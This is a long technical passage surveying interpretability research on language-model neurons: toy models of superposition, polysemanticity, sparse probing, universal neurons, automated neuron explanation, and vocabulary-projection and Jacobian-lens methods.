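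Related experiments suggest why features that share a neuron often look unrelated. Networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that usually occurred together, and to let features interfere if they never occurred together. A chess opening and a clause of French tax law seldom appear in the same sentence, so a network would lose little by using the same neuron for both.

### Five features in a plane

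When five equally important features are represented in two dimensions and are sparse enough, their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If each direction has length 1, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.309. Directions two steps apart are at 144 degrees and have a dot product of −0.809.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the five readings are

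$$(1,\ 0.309,\ -0.809,\ -0.809,\ 0.309).$$

The ReLU removes the two negative readings on its own. A bias of −0.309 also removes the two positive errors but reduces the correct reading to 0.691. The network can compensate by lengthening all five directions to about 1.20 and moving the bias to −0.447, which brings the reading for feature 1 back to exactly 1. Elhage and colleagues saw this kind of compensation in their trained networks. The compensation can't be exact for every value, because the bias is constant while the feature's value varies. If feature 1 has value 0.5, the reading is 0.28.

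The larger errors come when two features are active at once:

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (two steps apart) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring features reinforce each other when both are active, so the network recovers the right features but overestimates their values. When features 1 and 3 are active, it recovers neither and outputs feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive.

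No other bias would fix this. With directions of length 1, feature 2 gets a reading of 0.618 when it is absent and features 1 and 3 are active, but only 0.191 when it is present with feature 4. Any threshold high enough to reject the false reading would also reject the true one. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove a general test for whether some bias can always identify the right set of active features. For the pentagon, such a bias exists when one feature is active but not when two are.

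Such errors are tolerable if they are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, only about 2.3% of inputs have two or more active features.

One can also describe the pentagon as a way of dividing up a budget. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, define the capacity of a feature as

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. A feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and one in a pentagon has 2/5. The capacities cannot add up to more than *m*. The pentagon, where *m* = 2, reaches this limit, since 5 × 2/5 = 2.

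Scherlis and colleagues solved for the best way to divide dimensions among features in a related model with a quadratic output in place of the ReLU. Very important features get a full dimension, and unimportant ones get nothing. Features in between get a fraction of a dimension, but only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability *p* and otherwise zero has a kurtosis of 1/*p*, so it meets this condition only if it is active less than a third of the time.

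The pentagon itself may not appear in real models. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes resulted partly from their setup. Scherlis and colleagues' model also tends to form one large shared block, while the ReLU model forms small shapes.

A more basic limit on what we can learn about neurons from the pentagon is that this model's hidden layer is linear. Rotating the pentagon by any angle would leave the outputs unchanged. In this respect the hidden layer resembles the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, rather than the hidden layer of a feedforward block.

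### Neurons that share while they compute

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the same model. Many features lined up with individual neurons, but the task did not require the new ReLU. When the hidden layer had biases, for example, training made them positive, so the neurons behaved linearly.

They therefore chose a task that required the ReLU. The features now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had to output the absolute value of each one:

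$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_2 h + b).$$

Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), a network without superposition needs two neurons per feature to compute absolute values. With three features and six neurons, the trained network learned to use one pair of neurons for each feature in exactly this way.

The researchers then gave a network 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute values of 20 features without sharing neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. When they were sparse enough, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while others in the same layer represented many features.

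Many of the polysemantic neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Nearly all of their strongest activations would come from the main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those activations would consider the neurons monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that others had reported the same pattern in language models.

They also traced how some of the sharing worked. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If B is −1 and A is absent, the activation is 1/2. The neuron adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. If A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2. The neuron adds the correct 1 to A's output, but also adds 4 to B's, which should be zero. Another neuron prevents this error by inhibiting B's output whenever A is positive, strongly enough to push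 the total below zero, which the final ReLU then sets to zero. As a result, the network may miss B when A is also active.

Neither neuron would make sense on its own. The second appears to suppress B for no reason until one knows about the first neuron's side effect.

### Computing takes more room than storing

A layer that can store many features in few dimensions may not be able to compute as many new ones. Theorists have studied this difference using logical ANDs of two features, such as "the text is in French and it is about law". A set of 1,000 features has 499,500 possible pairs, so giving each AND its own neuron would be impractical.

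Shi and colleagues describe a layer, designed by Hänni and colleagues (2024), that uses shared neurons to compute whether both features in each pair are present. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its features are present. Averaging the activations of all the neurons connected to both A and B shows whether both features are present.

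Suppose each neuron connects to each feature with a probability of 10%. If only A and B are active, every neuron in the average has an activation of 2 − 1 = 1, so the average is 1. If A and C are active instead, only the neurons that also connect to C activate, which is about a tenth of the group, so the average is about 0.1. If C and D are active, a neuron needs connections to both, and the average falls to about 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in all three cases, but the errors grow as more features become active.

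For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required number of neurons grows no faster than the eighth power of log *d*, where *d* is the number of features. If the inputs are in superposition, this number grows roughly as the square root of *d*. These results describe growth and are a poor guide to actual sizes. For a million features, the eighth power of the base-2 logarithm is about 25 billion.

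In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) wanted a single, more flexible architecture that could compute any chosen list of $m'$ ANDs, in any order, by changing only its weights. A list of a million ANDs has about 2 to the power of 18.5 million possible orders, so the weights must hold at least about 18.5 million bits to distinguish them. A single square matrix with one bit per weight would need a width of about 4,300.

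In general, the width needed to compute $m'$ features must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ if the depth and the number of bits per weight stay fixed. Adler and Shavit also built a network that needs only slightly more, on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. It makes no errors when at most two features are active, and one can chain several such networks. Storing $m'$ features without computing them takes a width proportional to $\log m'$ when few are active at once. A layer can therefore store a number of features exponential in its width, but under these assumptions it can compute at most about the square of its width.

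Hänni and colleagues' layer computes about *d*²/2 ANDs with roughly √*d* neurons, which seems to beat this limit. The two results don't conflict, because the layer computes one fixed set of ANDs, which takes much less information to specify than an arbitrary list.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that the AND of every pair of features can be read from the activations of suitable random, untrained layers. Finding "French and legal" with a probe in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute it, and no evidence that later layers use it.

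### Do networks learn to compute this way?

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. The absolute-value network is one example where training did. Later work weakened a second example that had initially looked stronger.

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The trained network had a lower loss than the obvious solution, which gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the rest. They concluded that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons, which they called compressed computation.

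Bhagat and colleagues then found another explanation, which Shi and colleagues review. The network had a fixed random embedding and a connection that carried the input past the neurons. Together these made the task equivalent to fitting

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix *M* comes from overlaps between the embedding's directions. The network could therefore lower its loss by fitting the linear term *Mx*, without computing any additional ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues set *M* to zero, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network that already had it. Their curves came from single runs and they didn't work out the full mechanism, but this is good evidence that the original result depended on the linear term.

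*Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of the pairwise-AND task, raises a broader problem with the earlier toy models. Their hidden layers are smaller than their inputs, which makes it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from compressed computation.

The choice of loss also affects how many features a network handles. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the linear term and trained on the ReLU task alone. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest, but with the fourth power of the error, it handled all of them. Each feature then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

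To see why the exponent matters, suppose a network can either get half the features exactly right and miss the others by 1, or miss every feature by 0.75. Dropping half the features gives a lower average squared error (0.5 versus 0.56), but having features share neurons gives a lower average fourth-power error (0.32 versus 0.5). Language models aren't trained on either loss, so it's unclear which result applies better to them.

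### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that requires the features' directions to overlap and a single decoder to be able to recover the features to a chosen accuracy. A neuron can respond to several things even when neither condition holds.

In the simplest case, the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with "French" at (1, 0) and "legal" at (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. After a rotation of 45 degrees, "French" is at (0.71, 0.71) and "legal" is at (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers each feature without interference. The features are not in superposition, since the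 layer has a dimension for each.

An elementwise nonlinearity discourages such rotations, but it doesn't rule out mixed neurons, because the computation may call for them. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}.$$

Neurons that respond to *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* would look polysemantic to someone who expected one neuron for *x* and another for *y*. Similarly, a neuron may respond to a single concept that people have no word for, and its top examples could then look like unrelated topics. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts.

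Another possible cause is chance at initialisation. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have its own neuron. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for two features, and regularisation or noise that encouraged sparse activations then kept both features on that neuron. This is known as incidental polysemanticity.

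Some features would still share a neuron by chance even if a network had many more neurons than features. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron. Superposition lets a network represent features it would otherwise have to drop, but these chance collisions serve no purpose, and different starting weights might avoid them.

Scherlis and colleagues' capacity account is closer to superposition because it also explains sharing by a shortage of dimensions, but capacity measures only how much the directions overlap. A feature with a capacity of 2/5 may share its neurons with others, but we can't tell from that number alone whether any decoder can recover it accurately. The stricter definition of superposition requires recovery as well as overlap.

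These explanations have different practical consequences. If the features are merely rotated, a change of axes would separate them all. If they share a neuron by chance, better initialisation or training might reduce the sharing without hurting performance. If the network has more features than neurons, no change of axes can give each feature its own coordinate, and removing the sharing could make the model worse.

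### What theorists have proved, and what language models show

Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied how many features can be active at once before a network fails to read them. They used the model ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*) with features that are either 0 or 1, and counted a reading as successful if the right features came out positive, even if the values were wrong. If the *n* features are active at random and their directions are well spread out in *d* dimensions, the network almost always succeeds with up to roughly *d*/log *n* active features. If it has to succeed for every possible combination of active features, the limit for the arrangements they studied is only about √*d*.

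One example has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and the directions of any two features overlap by +1/7 or −1/7. A theorem guarantees that the network reads every combination of up to three active features correctly, but it also reads at least one combination of six correctly. A model could therefore work well on ordinary text and still fail on a few combinations of features.

The width needed to recover features also depends on how they are read. According to a result that Shi and colleagues attribute to Garg and colleagues (2026), a single linear map that must recover every combination of *k* active features needs a width that grows nearly as *k*². A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each hidden vector needs a width only roughly proportional to *k*. A neuron can't run such a search because it has only one or two read vectors and a nonlinearity.

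In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same toy model with 10,000 equally common and equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks represented one group of features and left the rest almost entirely unrepresented, although nothing distinguished the two groups beforehand. As the width grew, the unrepresented group shrank and then disappeared.

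Their explanation is a comparison of two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, whereas representing it causes interference that falls as the network gets wider. Guo and colleagues derive that the width at which every feature gets represented grows as

$$m^* \sim \bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}},$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of active features, and their experiments agree. By this formula, doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 raises the required width by about 74%, but doubling the total number of features raises it by only 13%. When some features are more common than others, the network represents the rare ones last. This suggests that a small language model may lack rare features altogether, in which case no method of reading its activations would find them.

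These theorems and experiments concern linear hidden layers, so they apply more directly to the residual stream than to feedforward neurons. They also assume that each feature has one fixed direction. Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a core hypothesis of the field that nobody has rigorously proved.

The evidence from trained language models is mostly indirect. In theory, if overlapping directions limit performance, loss should fall in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. Liu and colleagues (2025) compared open language models of different widths and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. However, Shi and colleagues note that this analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the final matrix that produces the token scores. It did not examine feedforward neurons. Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models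 should have less superposition, because they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this.

Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much rotation, training noise and a shortage of dimensions each contribute to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model. Researchers can make this comparison in toy models because they choose the features. In a language model, they first have to estimate the features, often with sparse autoencoders, and these methods usually assume that the model represents many sparse features as directions.

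## What did the first studies of language-model neurons find?

Most early studies of neurons in language models started with the texts that activated a neuron most strongly. Researchers found many neurons they could interpret this way, but their interpretations often changed when they searched other texts or looked at weaker activations.

### The feedforward block as a memory

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that a feedforward block works like a lookup table. Each neuron's read vector is a *key* that matches certain patterns in the text so far, and its write vector is the *value* that the block retrieves when the key matches. In a standard key-value memory, a softmax makes the match strengths add up to 1. A feedforward block has no such constraint, so many keys can match at once and the block adds up their values.

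To test the idea, the researchers took a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text and randomly picked ten of its 65,536 neurons from each layer. For each of the 160 neurons, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples.

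In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. One neuron in layer 5 responded mainly to texts ending in "press", as a verb or a noun, and a few of its examples concerned the news media. From layer 10 onwards, topics such as television shows were more common. A second test on 1,600 neurons supported this division. Deleting the last word of an example changed the activation more than deleting the first, but the effect was weaker in the upper layers.

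The annotation is weaker evidence than "a pattern for every neuron" suggests. Only one person annotated each neuron, and the threshold of three examples out of 25 was low. Geva and colleagues assumed that random sentences would rarely meet it, but they did not report testing this. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron could also mean that many of these neurons were polysemantic.

The evidence for the values was thinner. In the upper layers, at most 3.5% of neurons had a write vector whose most promoted word matched the next word in the neuron's strongest example, though this was far above the chance rate of 0.0004%. A single neuron also seldom determined a block's output. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. Researchers still use the key-value description,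 for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which compares neurons with learned features.

### One unit with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a control missing from earlier studies in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They fed 624,712 sentences from four datasets to BERT, an older Google model that represents whole sentences, and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given unit.

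Unit 221 seemed easy to interpret from any single dataset, but each dataset suggested a different description. Among questions from the website Quora, its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

The researchers then annotated groups of ten sentences without knowing whether a group was random or strongly activating. Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of the units, but also for 82% of random directions in the same space. They both found a pattern in 14% of the random groups of sentences. Each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets.

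Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction has no meaning. Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers checked pairs of units and common words, and in 1.9% of them the word became steadily more or less frequent along the unit's axis in all four datasets, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance in a single dataset.

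These units were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector, not the hidden units of a feedforward block. No elementwise nonlinearity makes these coordinates special, so it isn't very surprising that they did no better than random directions. We can't infer from the study how many feedforward neurons are readable, but it shows that a coherent set of top examples is not enough to establish a neuron's meaning.

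### How few neurons can detect a feature?

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, instead started with a feature and looked for the neurons that detect it. Their method, *sparse probing*, allows a linear probe to use only *k* of a layer's neurons. If the probe works well with *k* = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature. If it needs more, the layer may represent the feature with several neurons together. They probed for more than 100 features in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI.

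Researchers searched the early layers for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security", which mean something different from their parts. For each of 21 compounds, they found many neurons that seemed to detect it almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Three of them together could still identify "social security", because each responded to a different set of unrelated phrases.

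Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security". Each also has an activation of 3 on a different phrase, where the other two have an activation of 0. No single neuron can identify "social security", because each one activates more strongly on another phrase. But the three activations add up to 6 for "social security" and only 3 for any of the other phrases, so a threshold of 4.5 separates them. This scheme suits compound words because only one two-word phrase can end at any given position, so two phrases never activate the neurons at the same position.

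Gurnee and colleagues described this as the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. It is better evidence than a polysemantic neuron alone because it includes a way to recover the feature. But a probe that needs several neurons doesn't always indicate superposition. A model might have separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player", and a probe for "living female soccer player" would then need all three.

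Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single context. One was active almost only in French text. Another responded to the word "return" only in code written in Go. The researchers also ablated these neurons. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected the loss on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

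The researchers did not claim to have proven that such neurons were monosemantic. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and no one can search enough text to rule out a very rare second meaning. A probe's high score can also be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines *precision*, the share of detections that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. Yet less than half of the neuron's activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Headings were so rare in the random comparison text that they hardly affected the score.

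### Neurons that never activate, and neurons that recur

Researchers can also sort neurons by when they are active, without annotating any examples. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) did this for Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active.

Many neurons were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead. Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the sample.

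Among the living neurons in the same layers, the researchers looked for *token detectors*. To qualify, a neuron had to respond to only a few tokens (usually variants of one word), be active at least 95% of the time those tokens appeared, and have at least 95% of its activations on them. This test counts every activation, so it avoids the problem with top examples. The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors, less than a sixth of the number of neurons in just one of its layers. Together, the layers covered more than 10,000 tokens, mostly different ones in each layer. A similar analysis of two- and three-word sequences also found more specialised neurons in larger models.

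Other neurons responded to a token's position and ignored its content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered all 2,048 positions. Voita and colleagues pointed out that these neurons don't fit the key-value account, since their keys match no textual pattern and their values don't seem to promote any meaningful set of words. The 350-million-parameter model was an exception to much of this pattern and had no dead neurons. The only difference Voita and colleagues identified between it and the other models was that it applied normalisation after each block instead of before it.

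Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked whether separately trained models develop the same neurons. They compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, and expected that any neurons common to all of them would be easier to interpret. For each neuron *i* in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy *m* whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation available after randomly rotating the other copy's neurons:

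$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar{\rho}^{\,m}_{ij}\right).$$

Here *M* is the set of other copies, $\rho$ is the correlation with an actual neuron, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a rotated one. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 with actual neurons and 0.2 with rotated ones would score 0.6. The researchers called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5.

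Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.3%) counted as universal. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4% in GPT-2 Small. Most universal neurons had clear interpretations, and the most common kind responded to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons tracked the previous token, grammar or topics such as medicine.

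Gurnee and colleagues took the low share as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a model's behaviour. The test can't establish that on its own. The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and one model could use a single neuron to represent a feature that another model represents with three. A neuron can also be readable without having a counterpart in another model. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked universal neurons through training and found that over 80% remained universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the loss and the KL divergence.

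### GPT-4 as annotator

People could annotate a few hundred neurons but not a whole model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the annotation and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps.

1. *Explain.* Run the subject model on some 60,000 text excerpts of 64 tokens each. Show GPT-4 excerpts on which the neuron was highly active, with the activation for each token, and ask for a short description. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
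2. *Simulate.* Give GPT-4 the description and some text, but not the real activations, and have it predict how active the neuron would be on each token.
3. *Score.* Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score near 0 means that the explanation didn't help predict them. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. A score of 0.8 means that the predictions account for about 64% of the variance on the scoring texts. OpenAI said that most of these neurons weren't very interesting.

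A low score can result from a poor description, a simulator that misapplies a good one, or a neuron that no short description fits, so more than 0.3% of the neurons may be interpretable. A high score can also mislead, partly because scoring usually mixes strongly activating excerpts with random ones. Suppose a neuron has activations of 10, 6, 8 and 4 on the four tokens of a top excerpt and 0 on four random tokens. A simulator that predicts 7 for every token in the top excerpt and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 0.91, although its predictions miss all the differences within the excerpt. A LessWrong post, *explainer autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats*, describes this problem in tests on the residual stream, where explanations could separate top excerpts from random ones but couldn't explain the differences within an excerpt.

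### Explanations depend on the explainer

Bills and colleagues got higher scores when they used a more capable explainer or had GPT-4 revise its descriptions after considering counterexamples, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. A survey of neurons by this method therefore partly measures the explainer's skill. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, point out that scores fell sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain.

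Language models can write very different explanations of the same unit. Neuronpedia, a public website for such explanations, has two for a unit in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 Turbo's explanation is about words that indicate personal names or places, while GPT-5's mentions a specific basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals. Neither has a score, so a reader can't tell which is more accurate.

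Later work made explanations cheaper and better. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost about 1,300 dollars with an open model, compared with about 200,000 dollars using earlier methods. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to write the descriptions inexpensively. The descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. This is a large improvement in the explainer, but some neurons may still lack a good explanation, since even an expert may describe a polysemantic neuron poorly.

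Other systems run experiments to explain a neuron. MAIA proposes inputs for a neuron in an image model, observes the activations and uses them to design the next test. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies a similar loop to language models. Several AI agents propose hypotheses about a neuron, split its behaviour into separate meanings and revise each one using the activations. On three open models, the resulting explanations correlated better with real activations than single-pass explanations did. Some of the earlier low scores therefore probably came from using one short phrase to describe a neuron with several meanings.

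### What the strongest examples leave out

Even a skilled explainer can misread a neuron if it sees only the top examples. Gurnee and colleagues' probing study included a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responded to many unrelated phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens instead of 300 million, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". The larger search made the top examples more uniform but also more misleading, because someone who saw only those would have called it a German-word neuron.

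The same bias can affect how researchers check explanations. If they compare an explanation only with a neuron's top examples, they measure recall and can miss that the explanation is too broad. For example, if a neuron responds only to dogs, the explanation "animals" fits all its top examples. The explanation is wrong about cats and horses, but the top examples contain neither.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test to the GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, requiring each neuron to activate on all texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

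In image models, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that weaker activations matter because a neuron's influence on the output is spread quite evenly across inputs instead of being concentrated in those that activate it most strongly. Its method therefore describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as a large amount of "dog" plus a smaller amount of "pet", with weights fitted to the whole range of activations. In a later comparison, *Beyond Top Activations*, this method did best in both automated and crowdsourced tests, even when limited to one concept per neuron. The best average correlations in the automated test were still low, at 0.24 for one image model and 0.30 for the other. Language-model neurons may behave differently, but describing only their strongest activations also risks missing much of their influence.

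### Activation and effect

Even a perfect description of when a neuron activates might not explain what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the text that activates it most would be the same in both cases.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also tested whether intervening on a neuron affected the model's use of the concept named in the neuron's explanation. The most confident GPT-4 explanations had "little to no causal efficacy". A failed intervention on one neuron doesn't prove its description wrong, because other neurons may carry the same information. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found many near-duplicates among their universal neurons, including 105 that responded to the start of a text.

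Ablation helps to separate these cases. The French neuron's 8% effect in a small model shows that the model used what the neuron detected, while the 0.2% effect in a larger model suggests that the larger model relied mostly on other components. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a similar test in its scoring, rating an explanation by how well it predicts how the model's output changes when researchers alter the activation.

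## What does a neuron's output reveal about its job?

A neuron's write vector doesn't change after training, so the neuron's contribution to the residual stream always lies along the same line, even though the stream mixes it with the contributions of all the other components. Researchers can therefore study the write vector directly from the weights, and it is often easier to interpret than the texts that activate the neuron.

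### Comparing the write vector with the vocabulary

The simplest method treats the write vector as if it were the final state of the stream. One takes its dot product with the unembedding vector of every token,

$$\text{score}_t = w_{\text{out}}\cdot u_t,$$

and sorts the tokens by score. A positive activation promotes the tokens at the top of the list and suppresses those at the bottom. In a gated neuron, a negative activation does the reverse. This *vocabulary projection* uses the same dot product as direct logit attribution but leaves out the activation, so it describes what the neuron can do, not what it did on a particular text.

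Suppose a neuron has write vector (2, −1) and the vocabulary has four tokens.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Change in logit at activation 3 | Change in logit at activation −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 2.0 | +6.0 | −6.0 |
| London | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.7 | +5.1 | −5.1 |
| the | (0, 1) | −1.0 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| sang | (−0.5, 0.8) | −1.8 | −5.4 | +5.4 |

A researcher would probably label the positive pole "European capitals" and have trouble labelling the negative one.

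In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to neurons. The earlier key-value study had compared a write vector's single top token with the next word in the text, and rarely found a match. The whole group of top tokens was more informative, because the tokens often shared a concept. To test whether these lists were useful, the researchers increased the activations of a few GPT-2 neurons that promoted harmless words, and the model's toxicity fell by almost half. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the projection to read vectors and attention weights, so researchers can describe both a neuron's read and write vectors in tokens without running the model.

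However, every vector produces a list, even a random one. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If their unembedding vectors pointed in independent random directions, the best match for a random write vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07. In practice, related words tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so a random vector's list could even seem to have a theme. A readable list is good evidence only if it is clearly better than the lists of random vectors.

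### Why the lists are poor in early layers

A token list, like a direct logit score, leaves out whatever a neuron contributes through later blocks. An early neuron has dozens of blocks after it, and they may use the vector it writes in ways that the unembedding matrix doesn't capture.

Suppose the unembedding vector for "John" is (0, 1) and an early neuron writes (1, 0). The early neuron adds nothing directly to the score for "John". But if a later neuron reads the first coordinate and writes to the second, the early neuron promotes "John" indirectly.

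The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the unembedding to the whole stream at an intermediate layer and has the same weakness. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains that this method assumes early layers already represent information in the same form as the final layer. Although the stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, the meaning of a direction can change between layers.

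### Averaging what later layers do

A newer method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, estimates how the later layers transform a vector before it reaches the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

Imagine making a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and token position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. For small changes the relationship is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. The J-lens averages this matrix over many texts:

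$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream after layer ℓ at position *t*, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same or a later position *t′*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resembled pretraining text. The result is one square matrix per layer. They then read a stream vector *h* with

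$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. To read a neuron, one can put its write vector in place of *h*. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the result would be the ordinary logit lens.

In the "John" example, suppose the later neuron is active in half of all contexts. When active, it adds 0.8 to the second coordinate for each unit of the first, and otherwise it adds nothing. If we consider only one position, the average Jacobian turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.4), so the score for "John" rises from 0 to 0.4.

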